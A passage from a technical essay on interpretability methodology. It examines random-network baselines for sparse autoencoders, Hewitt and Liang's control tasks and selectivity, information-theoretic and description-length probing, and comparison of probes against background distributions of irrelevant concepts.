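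Another commenter blamed the way researchers evaluate autoencoders and offered to bet that the latents from random networks would be "qualitatively much worse". The thread also quotes a 2023 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many latents for single tokens, such as "file" and "nature", but could not make sense of the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

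These replies are mostly consistent with the paper. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may capture much more from trained models than from random ones, but they dispute that a high average score shows this. The 2023 experiment supports their objection, since the difference became clear only when people read the latents. A latent for "Stark" is interpretable and reflects a real correlation, but that correlation comes from the text, and the random network only preserves it.

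Random networks may also look more interpretable on language than on other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess models in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Words often correspond to concepts and most words are rare, so a latent that responds to one word looks like a latent for a rare concept. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not correspond to any single input.

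### Random autoencoders on trained models

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead used a trained language model, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, and made part of the autoencoder random. In one baseline they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another they fixed the encoder's directions, which largely determine when each latent is active. In a softer version of the random decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

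The baselines came close to fully trained autoencoders on the usual measures. On automatic interpretability, the best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained autoencoder 0.90. Sparse probing tests how well a single latent predicts a concept, such as a person's profession or the topic of a news story. Here the baseline scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoder 0.72, where guessing would give 0.50. In causal editing, researchers change latents so that the model outputs, for example, that Paris is in Japan, without changing its output about the language spoken there. The baseline scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoder 0.72.

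The probing and editing figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline came close to the trained autoencoder on every measure. The table shows one type of autoencoder at one layer of Gemma.

| Autoencoder | Share of variation reconstructed | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
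| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. The random decoder's 0.55 is only slightly higher, and nearly every autoencoder also scored close to 0.5 (0.48 to 0.53) at the other layer of Gemma and in a Llama model. These results are weak evidence about whether training matters.

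Training can also partly align the decoder "kept near random values" with useful directions. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the starting one, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these decoder directions have practically no chance of reaching a given true feature. That is right for an exact match, but partial alignment may be enough to edit a fact. They also repeated the experiment with a minimum cosine of 0.95, which limits the cosine with the useful direction to about 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.68, so the leeway explains at most some of the result.

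The random encoder is the most relevant baseline for the crud factor, because sparse probing depends on when latents are active. Its latents respond to arbitrary directions in a trained model, and only their thresholds and the decoder are learned. The best of its 73,728 latents for a given concept gets 64% accuracy on average, and its lead over guessing is about three-fifths of the trained autoencoder's. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, since with so many latents some will line up with any concept. They line up because the concepts are already spread across the model's activations.

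Trained autoencoders usually beat the baselines, but often by only a few hundredths, so whether the baselines "match" them depends on how large a difference matters. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons on each measure, with three training runs per autoencoder. The trained autoencoder was significantly better at reconstructing activations in all 30, at sparse probing in 21, and at causal editing in 20.

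Some of the measures are too noisy to detect differences that small. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. For the standard single-latent probing test, a difference between two single runs had to reach 0.035 to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.69 and 0.72. For automatic interpretability, the threshold was 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real. Scores on two other common measures, which test whether deleting latents removes a targeted concept, sometimes got worse as the autoencoder trained. Chanin, who develops autoencoders, concludes that the field needs better benchmarks. The most reliable benchmark in the audit used 113 probing datasets, while the standard test uses five.

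Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, and built every data point from about 20 of them. Some features were common and most were rare, as in real models. Four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each data point, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, this fourth type recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered three features out of 3,200. Autoencoders can therefore find the true features under favourable conditions, but reconstructing the data well is weak evidence that they have done so.

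Another way to check for real features is to retrain the autoencoder and see whether it finds the same directions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the agreement between training runs with the agreement between random sets of directions. When computing power was limited, the reconstruction could look finished even though agreement between runs was within 1.5% of the random baseline.

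### What beating a random network leaves open

A random-weight baseline controls for correlations that come from the input and the architecture, such as the words that tend to appear with a concept and whatever a wide random network makes readable to a probe. It does not control for any correlation that the trained network acquired by learning something other than the concept.

A probe can predict a label more accurately from a trained model than from a random network even if the trained model doesn't represent the concept being labeled. Suppose a model has learned to represent emotion but not deception, and a dataset contains emotional language in 80% of its deceptive statements and 20% of its honest ones. Suppose also that a probe can detect emotion with 95% accuracy in the trained model and 65% in a random network. A probe that labels emotional statements as deceptive will be right 77%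 of the time on the trained model (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2) and 59% of the time on the random one. The 18-point gap comes entirely from how well the probe detects emotion.

Sam Marks could decode the XOR of "Alice" and "not" from LLaMA-2-13B, but not after shuffling the model's weights. So this strange property passes a random-weight test, but few people would conclude that the model has a concept of it.

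The various baselines remove different parts of the background:

| Baseline | Correlations it removes | Correlations it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Those that the wording and the architecture supply | All those due to learning, including in the word vectors |
| Trained embeddings, other weights random | Also most of those in the learned word vectors | Those that the layers learned |
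| Partly trained network | Those present by that point in training | Those that came later, from learning the concept or anything else |
| Random latents in a trained network | Those that arbitrary directions pick up | Those along directions the network learned for related concepts |

Only the last baseline keeps the trained network, so it reflects some of what the network learned about other things. But it treats all directions alike. If a model has a strong direction for emotion, few random latents will lie close to it, whereas a probe trained to detect deception can easily align with it.

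A random-weight baseline can also be too strict, because a trained model may rely on a property even if a probe recovers it just as well or better from a random network. In Conneau and colleagues' experiments, the untrained encoder preserved a sentence's words better than the trained ones did. Sentiment in BERT could be a property that the model uses despite a poor comparison with the baseline. A random network contains sentiment information because the input words do, and trained BERT may contain no more of it but use it to predict words in a review. Equal probe scores show only that the trained network's score is not evidence of learning.

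How strongly a probe's better performance on a trained network than on a random one supports the claim that the trained network represents a concept depends on how often probes also do better on trained networks for concepts that nobody thinks those networks represent. If they nearly always do, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as it was for beating chance. None of these experiments measured that rate.

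## Control tasks and selectivity

A *control task* keeps the trained network but replaces the labels with random ones, whereas a random-weight baseline replaces only the network. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to check how far a probe has simply learned the task from its training labels.

### Building a control task

Suppose the real task is to tag every word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. The matching control task takes four steps.

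1. List the word types, meaning the distinct words. "The dog and the cat" has five words but four types.
2. Draw a random tag for each type, with each tag as likely as it is in the real data. "Dog" might become a preposition.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that same tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the new tags and score it on held-out sentences.

*Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

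Knowing that "cat" is tagged as an adverb in this scheme doesn't help predict the tag for "dog", so a probe has to memorise each word's tag separately. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus correct guesses on the rest. Each word must keep the same tag wherever it occurs. If each occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat guessing on new sentences, and the control would not measure memorisation.

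Hewitt and Liang built a second control for dependency edges, where the probe must find the word that each word grammatically depends on ("dog" depends on "barked" in "the dog barked"). The answer is a position in the sentence, so they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always point to the word itself, to the first word, or to the last. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) extends the idea to tasks about short sequences by giving each distinct pair or triple of words its own random label.

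### How selective probes are

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two context-dependent layers above its context-free word vectors. They trained their probes on nearly 40,000 sentences of newspaper text. A linear probe on the first layer tagged 97.2% of words correctly and got 71.2% of the random tags right, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Adding the hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the random one.

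Even the linear probe memorised a lot. ELMo's representations have 1,024 dimensions, and Cover's function-counting theorem implies that a linear classifier can fit arbitrary labels on about that many distinct points. The thousand most common words make up more than half of English text, so a score around 70% on the control task is not surprising. This estimate is rough because a word's representation changes with its context.

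The table gives real accuracy minus control accuracy for two kinds of probe on each task. The bilinear probe is the word-pair counterpart of a linear probe.

| Task and probe | Default settings | With dropout | Settings chosen for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 | 97.1 − 67.3 = 29.8 | 97.0 − 64.0 = 33.0 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 | 97.5 − 93.4 = 4.1 | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |
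| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 − 82.4 = 6.6 | 90.4 − 73.7 = 16.7 | 91.0 − 83.1 = 7.9 |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 − 93.0 = −0.7 | 93.8 − 93.1 = 0.7 | 90.5 − 84.3 = 6.2 |

Shrinking the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on parts of speech, presumably because grammatical regularities take fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary answers. On dependency edges, using fewer sentences lowered accuracy too much, and a penalty on large weights worked better. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe's input and hidden layers during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it made the nonlinear part-of-speech probes slightly less selective.

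Dropout raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. The text of Hewitt and Liang's paper gives 16.7 as the selectivity without dropout or other regularization, but the results table shows that this figure is for the probe with dropout. With default settings, the bilinear probe's selectivity was therefore 7.3 points higher than that of the probe with one hidden layer, rather than the 17.4 implied by the text.

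Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. Earlier studies had found that probes for part of speech did better on the first layer than on the second, and Hewitt and Liang's linear probe did too, with 97.2% against 96.6%. But its accuracy on the control task fell much further, from 71.2% on the first layer to 65.2% on the second, so the second layer had the higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0. They suggested that the first layer may not represent part of speech any better. It is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify each word and use that word's usual tag.

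They describe this reversal as consistent across all their probes, but for dependency edges on the first layer, the bilinear probe was both more accurate and slightly more selective (6.7 against 6.2). Even where the reversal holds, it doesn't settle the explanation, because a control probe's score measures how much a probe of that kind can memorise from a layer, not how much of the real score came from memorising.

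### Objections from information theory

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the distinction between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that learns it. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the labels T and the representation R, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the labels that R allows:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about a label before seeing the representation, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss on new data can't be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus that loss is a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the label. A probe that learns the task better gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex.

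They also objected to the control task itself. It removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting, since "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb. The ideal solution to the task is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

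The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang's nonlinear probe often mistook names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." for plural proper nouns. They suspected that the probe was flexible enough to detect the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combine them into a category that ELMo had not assigned. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the nonlinear probe made fewer errors overall, so the more selective linear probe is the more misleading one. But the nonlinear probe's accuracy was 97.3% and the linear probe's was 97.2%, so the overall error rates hardly support either side.

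The information-theoretic view of Pimentel and colleagues also has a problem. They argue that a contextual representation almost certainly identifies the word it came from. If so, it contains complete information about any label that depends only on the word, including randomly assigned tags. Mutual information therefore can't distinguish those tags from real parts of speech. The two differ in how easily a probe can extract them. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need a proper definition of ease of extraction, but they don't offer one.

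Their alternative to random labels is a *control function*, which degrades the representation instead of changing the labels. The result depends heavily on what the degraded version keeps. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT's representations left 0.23 bits, context-free word vectors learned from text left 0.39, and bare word identities left 0.64. BERT's gain was 0.16 bits over the learned vectors and 0.41 over the identities. For Turkish, the gains were −0.13 and 0.52 bits. A true gain can't be negative, so the negative Turkish figure also shows how rough these estimates are.

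Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two approaches. They wrote the probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. A low loss can come from an informative representation (large I) or from a probe that fits well (small KL), so Hewitt and Liang's distinction is a real one. Subtracting the real loss from the control loss gives

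control loss − real loss = I(T; R) + KL(control) − KL(real) + constant

If the probe fits both tasks equally well, the KL terms cancel and the difference tracks the information. Comparing a representation with its degraded version gives an expression of the same form. Zhu and Rudzicz concluded that the two methods are equivalent if the randomisation is good.

Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because a representation that identifies the word also determines its random tag. If the labels had been independent, the linear probe could not have predicted 71.2% of them correctly. The formula still works for a single representation, where the neglected information is a constant, but the KL terms need not cancel, and selectivity is supposed to detect a difference between them.

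The experiments don't show much agreement either. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings by both criteria, and the rank correlations were 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They called this high agreement because switching between accuracy and loss within one method gave correlations just as low. With thousands of probes, a correlation of 0.09 is easily significant, but a researcher who picked a probe by one criterion would learn almost nothing about its rank on the other.

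### Description length instead of accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure how easily labels can be extracted from representations. In their setup, Alice has a set of representations with their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In the version that is easier to run, she sends them in blocks.

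1. Alice sends the first block of labels without compression. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits, or about 5.5 bits for 45 tags.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.
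4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

The total is the description length, which is short if the probe predicts well after only a few examples. A second version instead counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights along with the labels, and it gave similar results.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Encoding the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

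| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the context-free vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, which makes sense because the random tags depend only on the word. But the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits as the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of ten probe sizes, but the real tags had a shorter description length for all ten. When Voita and Titov let training prune unneeded units, the probes for real tags kept between 33 and 75 units in each hidden layer, and the probes for random tags kept between 137 and 481.

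Description length is also steadier than accuracy. Changing the random seed reversed the order of the first and second layers by accuracy (97.48% against 97.31% with one seed, 97.38% against 97.48% with another), but description length ranked the first layer ahead both times. Selectivity had favoured the second layer. This disagreement doesn't refute Hewitt and Liang's explanation, since easy access to the word's identity would shorten the code for real tags too.

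Description length rewards any strong regularity, whatever its source. A short code is therefore evidence against memorisation, but not against a background correlation.

### A probe that passes one check and fails another

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case that contradicts this. They put a sentence and the word in question into GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained a prefix of 200 artificial token vectors, rather than a separate classifier, to make the model output the word's part of speech. They compared this prompting probe with a linear probe and a two-layer probe, then repeated the comparison on a GPT-2 with random weights. The table gives accuracy in percent.

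| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Two-layer | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the random network, the prompting probe scored barely above the 12.6% that comes from always guessing the most common tag, so by that test it learns the least on its own of the three probes. But it scored 74.48% on the control task, which makes it the least selective of them.

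Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the assumption that control accuracy measures only the probe. All three probes did much worse on random tags when GPT-2's weights were also random, so control accuracy also depends on how easily a probe can identify a word from its representation. With prompting, GPT-2's own layers process the prefix and can help memorise the tags. Hewitt and Liang had in effect relied on the same dependence when they used control scores to argue that ELMo's second layer makes word identity harder to recover. Control accuracy is best understood as a property of the probe and the representation together, so a difference in selectivity between two models may come from either.

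### Random labels do not reproduce background correlations

These objections all concern how well control tasks measure memorisation, but even a perfect measure of memorisation would not account for the crud factor. The crud factor consists of background correlations between meaningful concepts. A control task's labels are random, so they have no connection with topic, tone, length or anything else in language apart from the words they were attached to.

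Suppose we train the same kind of probe on the same layer for 100 yes-or-no concepts, each present in half of the same texts. The control score depends on the representation, the probe, the amount of data and how common each label is, but not on what the labels mean, so it is the same for all 100 concepts, apart from luck in the random draws. If the control score is 55% and the probe for deception scores 80%, deception has a selectivity of 25 points. But if 60 irrelevant concepts score higher, deception is still in 61st place, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order.

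A probe can therefore be highly selective for a concept when its result is still crud. In the earlier invented example, the model represents emotion but not deception, and a probe for deception labelled 77% of statements correctly by detecting emotional language. A probe trained with a random label for each statement would be right about 50% of the time on new statements. The selectivity for deception is about 27 points, all of it due to emotion.

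In this example, selectivity is accuracy minus chance. The same is true in real studies whenever the random labels aren't tied to anything that recurs in the test set. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes on the representations of pairs of country names to predict whether the two countries share a border. When they shuffled the labels as a control, accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six models, about what coin flips would give. Selectivity was 0.34 for BERT and 0.36 for Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

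Those selectivities restate the accuracies of 86% and 85%. Like a test against the zero null, they can't separate knowledge of borders from the tendency of neighbouring countries to appear in similar texts. Liétard and colleagues also used probes to predict the coordinates of cities and countries. The errors were well below those of the shuffled control in every case but still averaged between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometres.

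*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) uses plain random labels as a control on models that forecast time series. The control stays near chance throughout, and the paper acknowledges that it does not measure the probe's capacity and that selectivity tracks raw accuracy.

A classifier can be selective without using a network's representations. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) tested classifiers on questions in seven languages. For Arabic, the best probe on a multilingual language model was 85.7% accurate, with a selectivity of 0.20. A baseline classifier made of decision trees was 97.4% accurate, with a selectivity of 0.83, presumably because particular words reveal the class. The study's selectivity scores can't all be plain differences in accuracy, since one is higher than the corresponding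 accuracy. Whatever the scale, a high score can't show what a network encodes if a classifier without access to the network scores higher.

This conflicts with the advice in a recent survey by Barez and colleagues, who recommend reporting control tasks to tell genuine decodability from spurious exploitation. They write that high selectivity indicates a probe succeeds because "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". That claim is true if "encodes" means only that a probe can decode the property, but a good score on held-out data already shows that. Any stronger meaning conflicts with the same survey's warning that a probe for part of speech may be detecting word frequency. A probe that relied on word frequency would look selective, because frequency helps to predict real tags but not random ones.

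Control tasks do catch the errors they were designed for. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a nonlinear probe seemed able to predict an object's colour from the representations of six language models, with the correct colour among its top ten guesses at least 82% of the time. But there were only about eight colours, so a probe could score this well by always listing the common ones. In one Llama model, the probe scored 82.4% on the real labels and 88.2% on the control, and the real score was not higher in any of the six models. Without the control, the study would have reported six false positives. The same control would not have caught a probe that detected whether the object was a plant and guessed green.

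### Controls aimed at one confound

Hewitt and Liang assigned their random labels by word because they suspected that probes relied on word identity. Researchers who suspect that probes rely on a different property can assign random labels by that property instead.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this with position. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer questions from 25 reasoning tasks, both by writing out their reasoning step by step and by answering directly. They then took the representation of each token in the written reasoning and inserted it into the direct-answer run. They labelled the representation "recovering" if the resulting answer was correct and "failed" otherwise. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the representation alone and tested it only on questions that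 were not in its training set.

Representations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by detecting a token's position in the text. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to check for this.

The *origin control* gives every representation at a given position the same random label. For example, all 12th tokens might be labelled "recovering" and all 13th tokens "failed". This is Hewitt and Liang's control task with positions in place of words, and it measures how well a probe can memorise positions. The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among the tokens at each position. If 30% of 12th tokens are labelled "recovering" before the shuffle, 30% still are afterwards, but not the same ones. A probe can beat chance on the shuffled labels only by using the real relation between position and success.

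| Mean AUROC over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against the within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The within-position control is more informative because it keeps the suspected confound at its true strength. Position alone gives AUROCs of about 0.55 and 0.53, only a little above chance, so it can't account for scores of 0.84 and 0.80. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but that is a weak requirement, since a probe can meet it while scoring barely above chance. For Qwen on causal judgement questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.524 and its selectivity was 0.042.

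Shuffling the labels within a position destroys every other relation between labels and representations, so the remaining 0.284 and 0.263 may include other confounds. For example, a probe might detect which representations come from easier questions. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for that. A probe might also detect tokens that spell out the answer, and those tokens could well be the ones that produce the answer when inserted elsewhere.

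Mehrafarin and Konstas report some evidence against explanations that are specific to one task. Probes trained on one task scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 pairs for each model, with a mean AUROC of 0.663 for LLaMA and 0.630 for Qwen. The within-position control probes barely transferred (0.518 and 0.507). A confound shared by most of the tasks, such as whether a token belongs to the answer, could still transfer.

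*Refit the Probe* (2026) examines small networks that track a changing quantity, such as whether the count so far is odd or even. Its control swaps whole label sequences between inputs, so each sequence still changes realistically over time but belongs to the wrong input. On the odd-or-even task, average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time. A gap this large is more convincing in an artificial task than it would be in ordinary text, because the researchers generate the inputs and few other properties vary with the label.

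When wording is the suspected confound, a classifier that uses only the text is a more useful control than random labels. *Excess Separability* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model saw a set of test questions during training. Old and new questions may differ in style, so the paper requires two controls: a task with random labels and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets.

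*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses three controls. One shuffles the training labels, one compresses each representation into 64 random combinations of its activations, and one replaces the representations with counts of short character sequences from the text. Only the character-count control addresses background correlations, and it covers only those that show in the spelling.

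Memorisation is a smaller worry for probes that aren't trained on the data they score. The probes in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) are differences between the average representations of two contrasting sets of prompts, applied unchanged to new data. The study compares them with directions computed from randomised labels and with randomised directions. These two controls differed more in the spread of their scores than in their averages, so a probe could exceed both averages by the same amount but stand out against only one of the controls. The study therefore divides each difference by the spread of that control's scores, whereas selectivity as Hewitt and Liang defined it subtracts a single number without accounting for spread.

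## Comparing a concept with irrelevant concepts

Meehl thought the proper baseline for a theory is the crud factor in its field. For a probe, this means replacing the zero null with a *background distribution*, the spread of scores that the same kind of probe gets on many irrelevant concepts. Ferguson and Heene did this with survey data. In a network, the irrelevant concepts come from the same language as the concept of interest, and the probes read all of them from the same trained model, so the comparison includes background correlations that random labels and random weights leave out.

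Comparison with even one irrelevant variable can show that a test is bad. Meijer (2021) compared the activity of about 40,000 mouse neurons with the prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum at the time of the recordings. About 70% of the neurons correlated significantly with one of the prices, and about 35% still did after a Bonferroni correction. The cause was slow drift rather than crud. Two signals that both change slowly often correlate by chance, and the usual test treats every moment as an independent observation. A researcher can see the problem without knowing its cause. If a neuron correlates with running speed no more strongly than neurons typically correlate with Bitcoin, the correlation is hardly evidence that the neuron responds to running.

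### Building a background distribution

For a probe, the procedure has five steps.

1. Write down the hypothesis and a list of natural concepts that it says nothing about. For a hypothesis about deception, these might include whether a text is in the past tense or mentions the weather.
2. Label texts from the same source for each concept, with the same number of examples and the same share of positives as for the target.
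3. Measure how well a simple classifier predicts each label from the words alone. Keep the concepts on which it does about as well as on the target.
4. Train the same kind of probe on every concept and score it on held-out texts. If the researcher searched for the best layer for the target, repeat the search for every irrelevant concept.
5. Calculate p as in the test against randomised networks, with K irrelevant concepts in place of the random copies:

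p = (1 + number of irrelevant concepts that score at least as high as the target) / (K + 1)

Suppose a deception probe has an AUROC of 0.80, and 12 of 99 irrelevant concepts score at least as high. Then p is (12 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.13, although a test against 0.5 on the same data could easily give a p-value below one in a million. The formula treats the target as one more draw from the pool of irrelevant concepts, so the p-value is only as reliable as the match between the target and the pool. The irrelevant concepts also need to differ from one another. Scores for twenty variations on "mentions the weather" would be strongly correlated, so together they would add little more than one concept.

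Class balance matters because it determines how accurate guessing would be, and because a rare concept gives the probe fewer positive examples to learn from. Surface predictability matters because a concept with a distinctive vocabulary is easy to read from almost any representation. If wording alone reveals deception 75% of the time and the irrelevant concepts only 60%, deception will stand out for a reason that has little to do with the network. Irrelevant concepts that are easier to predict than deception hide real results. For example, a probe can detect mentions of the weather almost perfectly from a short list of words, so a deception probe would have little chance of beating it.

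A concept unrelated to the target in ordinary language may still be related to it in a particular dataset. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained probes to detect negative sentiment in Amazon reviews. Reviewers refer to themselves about equally often in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%). Klein resampled the training data so that 90% of the negative reviews and only 10% of the positive ones mentioned the reviewer, then tested the probes on reviews with edits such as changing "Would recommend" to "I would recommend".

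In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, these edits moved the sentiment scores of equally accurate probes by 11% to 22% of the gap between negative and positive reviews. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, typically moved scores by 1% to 6% across Klein's experiments. The systematic shift mostly disappeared when the training data no longer linked the first person to sentiment.

In the skewed dataset, "refers to the writer" would be a poor choice of irrelevant concept. A probe for it could score well by detecting sentiment, so the background scores would partly reflect the target concept. Researchers should check how strongly each irrelevant label correlates with the target label in the data they use.

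*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested each concept's probe on other concepts' labels in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and the probes scored at chance on unrelated concepts. This is good evidence that the probes don't all detect one shared property. But it is a different comparison from ranking each probe's score on its own concept against a background distribution of such scores, where no probe would stand out because all of them were nearly perfect.

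### Kording's test for a single correlation

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording gives a formula for this kind of comparison on his web page *The Crud Factor*. The formula applies to a single correlation, such as that between a label and the score along a direction fixed in advance.

The first step is to put the correlation on the Fisher scale, atanh(r) = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). On this scale, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. The usual test divides atanh(r) by that number. Kording adds a second source of variation, by assuming that the true value for a random pair of variables in the field follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. Independent variances add, so the test statistic becomes

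z = |atanh(r)| / √(σ² + 1/(n − 3))

If r = 0.15, n = 10,000 and σ = 0.1, then atanh(r) is 0.151. The usual test divides this by 0.010 and gets 15.1, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵¹. The crud-aware test divides it by √(0.01 + 0.0001) = 0.1005 and gets 1.50, with a p-value of 0.13. A correlation of 0.15 is therefore overwhelming evidence that the true correlation isn't zero, but it is ordinary for a field with this much crud.

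| Examples | Usual z for r = 0.15 | Crud-aware z |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 1.44 |
| 10,000 | 15.1 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 47.8 | 1.51 |

The two sources of variation are equal when n = 1/σ² + 3, which is 103 for σ = 0.1. Beyond that point, collecting more data mostly makes the estimate of the background more precise. Even unlimited data would not raise the crud-aware z above 1.51. With this σ, a correlation has to exceed about 0.19 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

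The result depends heavily on σ, and the best way to estimate σ is to measure many irrelevant pairs. The value of 0.1 is at least plausible for psychology. Weinerová and colleagues found that the middle 95% of non-significant published correlations, ignoring signs, lay between 0 and 0.21, and a background with σ = 0.1 would give almost the same range. The comparison is rough because their range includes sampling error and excludes all significant correlations.

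Kording also derives σ from the principal components of the variables. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the components' variances, then

σ = √(λ₁² + λ₂² + …) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

With D components of equal variance, σ is 1/√D, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to 100 such components. In real data a few components are large and many are small. Researchers often adjust for the large ones, but much of the crud remains. For example, with 200 components whose variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, σ is 0.22. Removing the ten largest lowers it to 0.10, and removing the thirty largest lowers it only to 0.09.

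There is also a limit on how well any test of this kind can work. Suppose a direct causal link adds μ to a pair's background value on the Fisher scale, and half of all pairs have such a link. With unlimited data, the researcher knows each pair's value exactly but doesn't know how much of it is background. The best rule is to cut halfway, at μ/2, and it is wrong with probability

Φ(−|μ| / 2σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If the causal effect is the same size as the background (μ = σ), 31% of the decisions are wrong. With σ = 0.1, getting the error down to 5% takes an effect of about 0.33.

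When μ = σ, a pair with a causal link passes the cut-off 69% of the time, compared with 31% for a pair without one. The likelihood ratio is 2.2, close to the factor of 2 that Meehl reached by thinking about signs. A stricter cut-off makes a pass more informative, but a cut-off at the 0.05 level would miss 83% of the causal links.

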